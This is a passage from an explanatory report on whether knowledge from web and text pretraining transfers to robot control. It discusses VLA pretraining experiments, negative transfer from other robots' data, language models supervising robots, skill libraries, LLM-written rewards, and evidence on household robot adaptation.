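Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the approach in 2023. It produced movements as tokens, like words, with no added network. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026), a report for investors, says RT-2 succeeded on 62 percent of tasks it had not trained on, nearly double the rate of its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also a much larger model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from web data.

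### What happens without pretraining

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training the same controller designs with and without pretraining. The controllers learned from recordings of real robots and then performed four tasks in a simulator, such as picking up a carrot and stacking a cube. Each success rate comes from 96 attempts.

| Starting point and training | Qwen2.5VL-3B | Paligemma-1 |
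| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, all parameters adjusted | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| Pretrained, word embeddings fixed | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Pretrained, image-processing part fixed | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| No pretraining | 15.8% | 14.5% |

Pretraining at least tripled the success rate, but only when robot training could change how the model processed images. When that part was kept fixed, the pretrained model Paligemma did no better than a controller with no pretraining. Keeping the word embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) fixed made little difference.

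Simulated images look different from photographs, which might have explained the result. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3VL-4B, an extra stage of training in which it learned to predict robot movements from real photographs. They then trained the controller as before, keeping the model's image-processing part unchanged. Success was 27.6 percent without the extra stage and 45.7 percent with it. When they also kept the image-processing part unchanged during the extra stage, success was 28.0 percent. They conclude that describing a picture and controlling an arm require different visual information. For example, a model can identify a mug without locating its handle to the nearest millimetre.

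A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it would control a robot. In one simulator, the smallest model tested, KosMos-2, scored highest at 60.4 percent with 1.7 billion parameters, while a Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 44.8 percent. In a second simulator, models that were better at answering questions about images tended to control robots better. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on extra questions about robot scenes, such as where to point or how far away an object was, but this did not improve any model's control.

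Other experiments suggest that a fairly small language model is enough. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that controllers without pretraining did much worse. Doubling the pretrained model from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters improved performance on one benchmark by 18.1 percent, but doubling it again added less than 1 percent. *AVA-VLA* (2025) reports tests of an existing controller, OpenVLA-OFT, on ten long tasks in a simulated kitchen and similar scenes. The controller succeeded 89.4 percent of the time with a language model of half a billion parameters and 90.0 percent with one of 7 billion. It reached 94.5 percent when its starting model had also trained on robot data.

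### Robot data can transfer worse than web data

Data from some robots does not always help another, though. Ye and colleagues started with two copies of a vision-language model and gave one additional training on 232,600 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many kinds of robot. They then trained both copies on demonstrations from a simulated humanoid.

| Humanoid demonstrations | Web pretraining only | With Open X-Embodiment added |
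| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2,400 | 39.4% | 17.7% |
| 24,000 | 53.8% | 27.8% |

The copy that had seen other robots did worse with 24,000 demonstrations than the other copy did with 2,400. In Hernandez and colleagues' terms, the effective data transferred was negative. Ye and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so different settings might reduce the damage.

Robot data helped more when it more closely matched the robots being tested. InternData-A1, a simulated dataset that includes some of the robots in a two-armed benchmark, raised success on that benchmark from 50.3 to 63.6 percent when target data was scarce. The benefit almost disappeared when target data was plentiful, and the same data worsened the humanoid's performance. Web pretraining, by contrast, helped on every benchmark Ye and colleagues tried. General knowledge from text and images seems to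 carry over to a new robot more easily than movements recorded on a different one.

Even with that knowledge, 240 demonstrations produced a success rate of only 9.8 percent, so most of the learning still had to come from robot data. Some of the missing knowledge may be about how words translate into movement. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a training stage that hides the camera images and has the model predict movements from instructions alone. Controllers trained this way later succeeded more often than those that skipped the stage, including on real robots. If web text had already taught the model how to turn an instruction such as "slide the drawer open" into motion, the extra stage should have added little.

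Ye and colleagues also tested their model on 11 real tasks. It succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, even though π0.5 had much more robot training. Starting from a web-trained model evidently helps on real robots, but the model failed every time it tried to fold a dishcloth or wipe a table.

### Why better language models have helped robots so little

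*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a better chatbot won't automatically lead to a better robot if robots only need models with a few billion parameters. Robot companies mostly use small vision-language models to interpret commands and recognise objects, and these models already do that well enough. The robot maker Figure, for example, uses one with 7 billion parameters. These companies' progress depends mainly on their own robot data.

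The essay's main claim is that this could change abruptly. A much more capable model might control robots itself, or use smaller controllers for individual movements. It might also write realistic simulators, work out the missing actions in existing video or invent a better training method. A robotics company could then improve its robots quickly without first collecting more recordings, so a forecast based on past growth in robot data would be too pessimistic.

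The essay lists possibilities rather than making a forecast, and it includes good reasons for doubt. One caveat in the full text, which the author posted on Substack as ameliakmichael, is that robots may need information that only slow, tedious data collection can supply. It may be a sign of this that coding agents are already very useful in related fields but have not dramatically accelerated robotics. Ordinary VLA training could also produce highly capable robots first, leaving frontier models with little to add.

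### Language models as supervisors

Language models can already control robots directly in a limited way, but the results depend heavily on the tools they can use. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, their employer, and from other companies. In one test, a model looked at camera images and sensor readings and chose each movement of a simulated arm. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tests such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 percent of them, and several models completed none.

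Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent when it could place a pointer on the image to get an object's name and distance. Most other visual aids made little difference. The models could often recognise what was in the picture but had trouble locating it precisely.

The models were also too slow to keep a legged robot upright in real time. That would take about 83 commands a second, but they could produce only 0.2 to 0.4, so they would have to become 200 to 400 times faster. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models produced their answers, but even then no model got a humanoid to stand up.

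Berman and colleagues then let the language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, every language model did better than it had alone but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor, because the language models overruled good movements too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, the best supervisors sometimes succeeded.

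Tests on a real four-legged robot exposed similar problems. In one run, the model identified a small rubbish bin as safely to the left, then walked the robot straight into it. The robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped it. No model successfully steered the robot around one loop of the office corridors.

### Teach-and-Grow Learning

Nie and colleagues give the language model much better tools. Their system, Teach-and-Grow Learning, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to plan and leaves the movements to conventional planners, controllers and, where useful, a VLA. The system starts with a few successful demonstrations of a task. It divides each one where something important changes, such as when the robot picks up a container, and matches the segments that achieve the same thing. For each set of matching segments, it then writes a reusable "Skill Block" that records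 the goal, the situations it applies to, a general strategy, a test for success and ways to recover.

When the robot faces a new scene, the language model chooses a block and the tools calculate the grasp and path from the current camera images. After each step, the system checks whether the intended change happened. If it didn't, the model can look again, try another method or ask for one more demonstration. The system keeps a library of blocks that have passed its tests, along with notes on past failures. Learning a task this way doesn't change any model's parameters, so the developer doesn't have to collect a large dataset or retrain.

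Nie and colleagues' system succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on LIBERO and 92.4 percent on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the lighting, camera position and wording of the instructions. Both results are excellent for a method that needs only a few demonstrations per task. But LaST-R1 also scored 99.9 percent on LIBERO, and several other methods exceeded 98, so that benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems. On LIBERO-Plus, Nie and colleagues' system had the highest overall score, with the next best method at 89.7 percent, but it did worse than the best competitors when the camera moved (87.3 percent against 92.8) or the image was noisy (89.9 against 95.6).

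All these tasks were simulated, and the evidence that a growing library helps with later tasks is very weak. With six blocks in the library, the robot failed all six evaluations, and with two more blocks it succeeded in four. If the new blocks had made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Nie and colleagues also propose a scaling law in which errors on future tasks fall as useful experience grows, but they have not yet tested it.

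The contrast with Berman and colleagues' result of 5.5 percent on LIBERO shows how much the tools contribute, although they don't explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different language models and one provided demonstrations. Planners that calculate a safe path and controllers that follow it are the product of decades of engineering, which a language model doesn't have to reproduce. The approach should work best where such tools already exist. For example, a planner can find a route for a rigid box more easily than it can predict how a wet towel will fold.

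### Rewards and simulators written by models

A language model can also make robot data easier to produce without controlling the robot. Reinforcement learning in simulation requires someone to write a reward function, the program that scores each attempt. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to write these functions for 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 proposed several functions, the software trained a controller with each, and GPT-4 revised the best function after seeing the results. On 83 percent of the tasks, GPT-4's reward functions produced better controllers than reward functions written by human experts.

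Berman and colleagues gave each language model four hours and a graphics processor to train a controller for a legged robot, and let it choose the reward function, the training environment and the controller's design. The more advanced models trained controllers that got a simulated four-legged robot to stand reasonably well, but none of them succeeded with a humanoid. On simpler tasks, nearly all the models got better results by writing a control program directly. Automating the whole process is evidently harder than writing a reward for an environment that people have already built.

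Such automation reduces the work of designing a task, but it doesn't make the simulated physics more accurate. Text can help a little with that, because people have published typical values for many physical constants. In the earlier example of a robot holding a 1-kilogram object between two fingers, if the friction coefficient could be anything from 0.1 to 1, a controller that must always hold on has to press with 49 newtons. If published tables narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, it needs only about 12 newtons. In 2024 Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 choose such ranges as well as the rewards, and trained a controller that kept a real four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball. But a robot can't learn from the tables that a particular object is greasy, so it still has to measure or react to the difference.

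### Experiments planned from text

Planning may matter more in a laboratory than in a kitchen, because much of a laboratory's physical work is already standardised. A machine can measure out two liquids equally well whether or not the experiment is a good idea. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed that a language model could do some of this planning. Their system, Coscientist, connected GPT-4 to the web, technical manuals and laboratory equipment. It looked up two well-known palladium-catalysed reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the code for the equipment. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended compounds.

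This showed that a model could turn written chemistry into a working experiment, but both reactions were already well documented. It didn't measure how many experiments the model would save a chemist looking for something new.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 possible recipes, ten of which work. Testing them in random order takes an average of 91 experiments to find the first success. If a model uses published chemistry to pick 100 recipes, and five of those work, the average falls to about 17. At $500 per experiment, the search costs about $8,400 instead of $45,500. In this example, what the model learned from text replaces about 74 experiments, which is a form of effective data transferred.

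The remaining experiments still cost $500 each and take as long as before. The saving also depends on how much researchers have published about similar recipes. In a field that nobody has studied, the model's shortlist might be no better than a random one.

### Few robots have shown that they can adapt

Transfer from text should be most visible when a robot encounters something new. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks in factories, homes and navigation.

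They advise readers not to assume transfer to new objects, places or tasks, which they found developers rarely demonstrate. Among the six household tasks, developers demonstrated it only for laundry folding and bedroom tidying. One Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar bedrooms almost as well as a model trained in the test homes.

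Both successes relied on a lot of physical data, so they don't show that web knowledge was responsible. Rivière and Denain do report that pretrained robot models now tend to match or beat those trained for a single task, and that every leading company working on the hardest tasks uses one. But their review counts models trained on video, simulations and robot recordings as pretrained, as well as those built on text and images.

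Precise skills look much more specialised. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, but the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain think this means it had trained on that particular lock. The task was part of a set of challenges on which the company's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time, usually after training on less than nine hours of task-specific data. The creator of the challenges told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected such tasks to require force sensors, but more demonstrations were enough. Needing so little data suggests that broad pretraining made each demonstration more useful, but the robots still needed demonstrations of the task.

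Robots can perform far worse outside the laboratory than benchmark scores suggest. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index. That figure can't be compared directly with the 99.9 percent success rate on LIBERO, because success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but a high score in a simulated kitchen doesn't mean that a robot is ready to work in a real kitchen.

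Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026, before Nie and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra. The review's finding also rests partly on missing evidence, since a company that demonstrates its robot on one lock has not shown that the robot would fail on another. But companies have good reason to show transfer when they achieve it, so its absence from most demonstrations is at least a bad sign.

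### When planning can make up for clumsy hands

This evidence could mean that transfer will spread language's advantage to physical domains. Web pretraining at least tripled success in Zhang and colleagues' test, and Nie and colleagues' system learned new tasks from a few demonstrations. But the evidence could also mean that text supplies the plan, while physical skill still has to come from physical data or from engineers. The small benefit from larger language models and the need to retrain the part that processes images support this second interpretation.

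The second reading fits the current evidence better, but planning and physical skill are less separate than it suggests. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot completes each one 90 percent of the time. Even with a perfect plan, it finishes the task only 59 percent of the time. If a language model notices every failure and has the robot try that step once more, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole task 95 percent. Better supervision then raises the success rate as much as a large improvement in physical skill would, without any new training data.

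Retrying works only if the robot is already fairly competent. If each step succeeds 10 percent of the time, allowing one retry per step raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.001 percent to 0.02 percent. The calculation also assumes that the robot can try again after a failure. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up, but Rivière and Denain note that mistakes in cooking are often impossible to undo.

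Text should therefore help physical domains soonest where machines can already perform the individual steps and mistakes do little damage, as in sorting rigid objects or running standard laboratory procedures. It will probably help least with tasks such as handling soft food or fitting tight parts, where the movement itself is difficult and a failed attempt can ruin the material.
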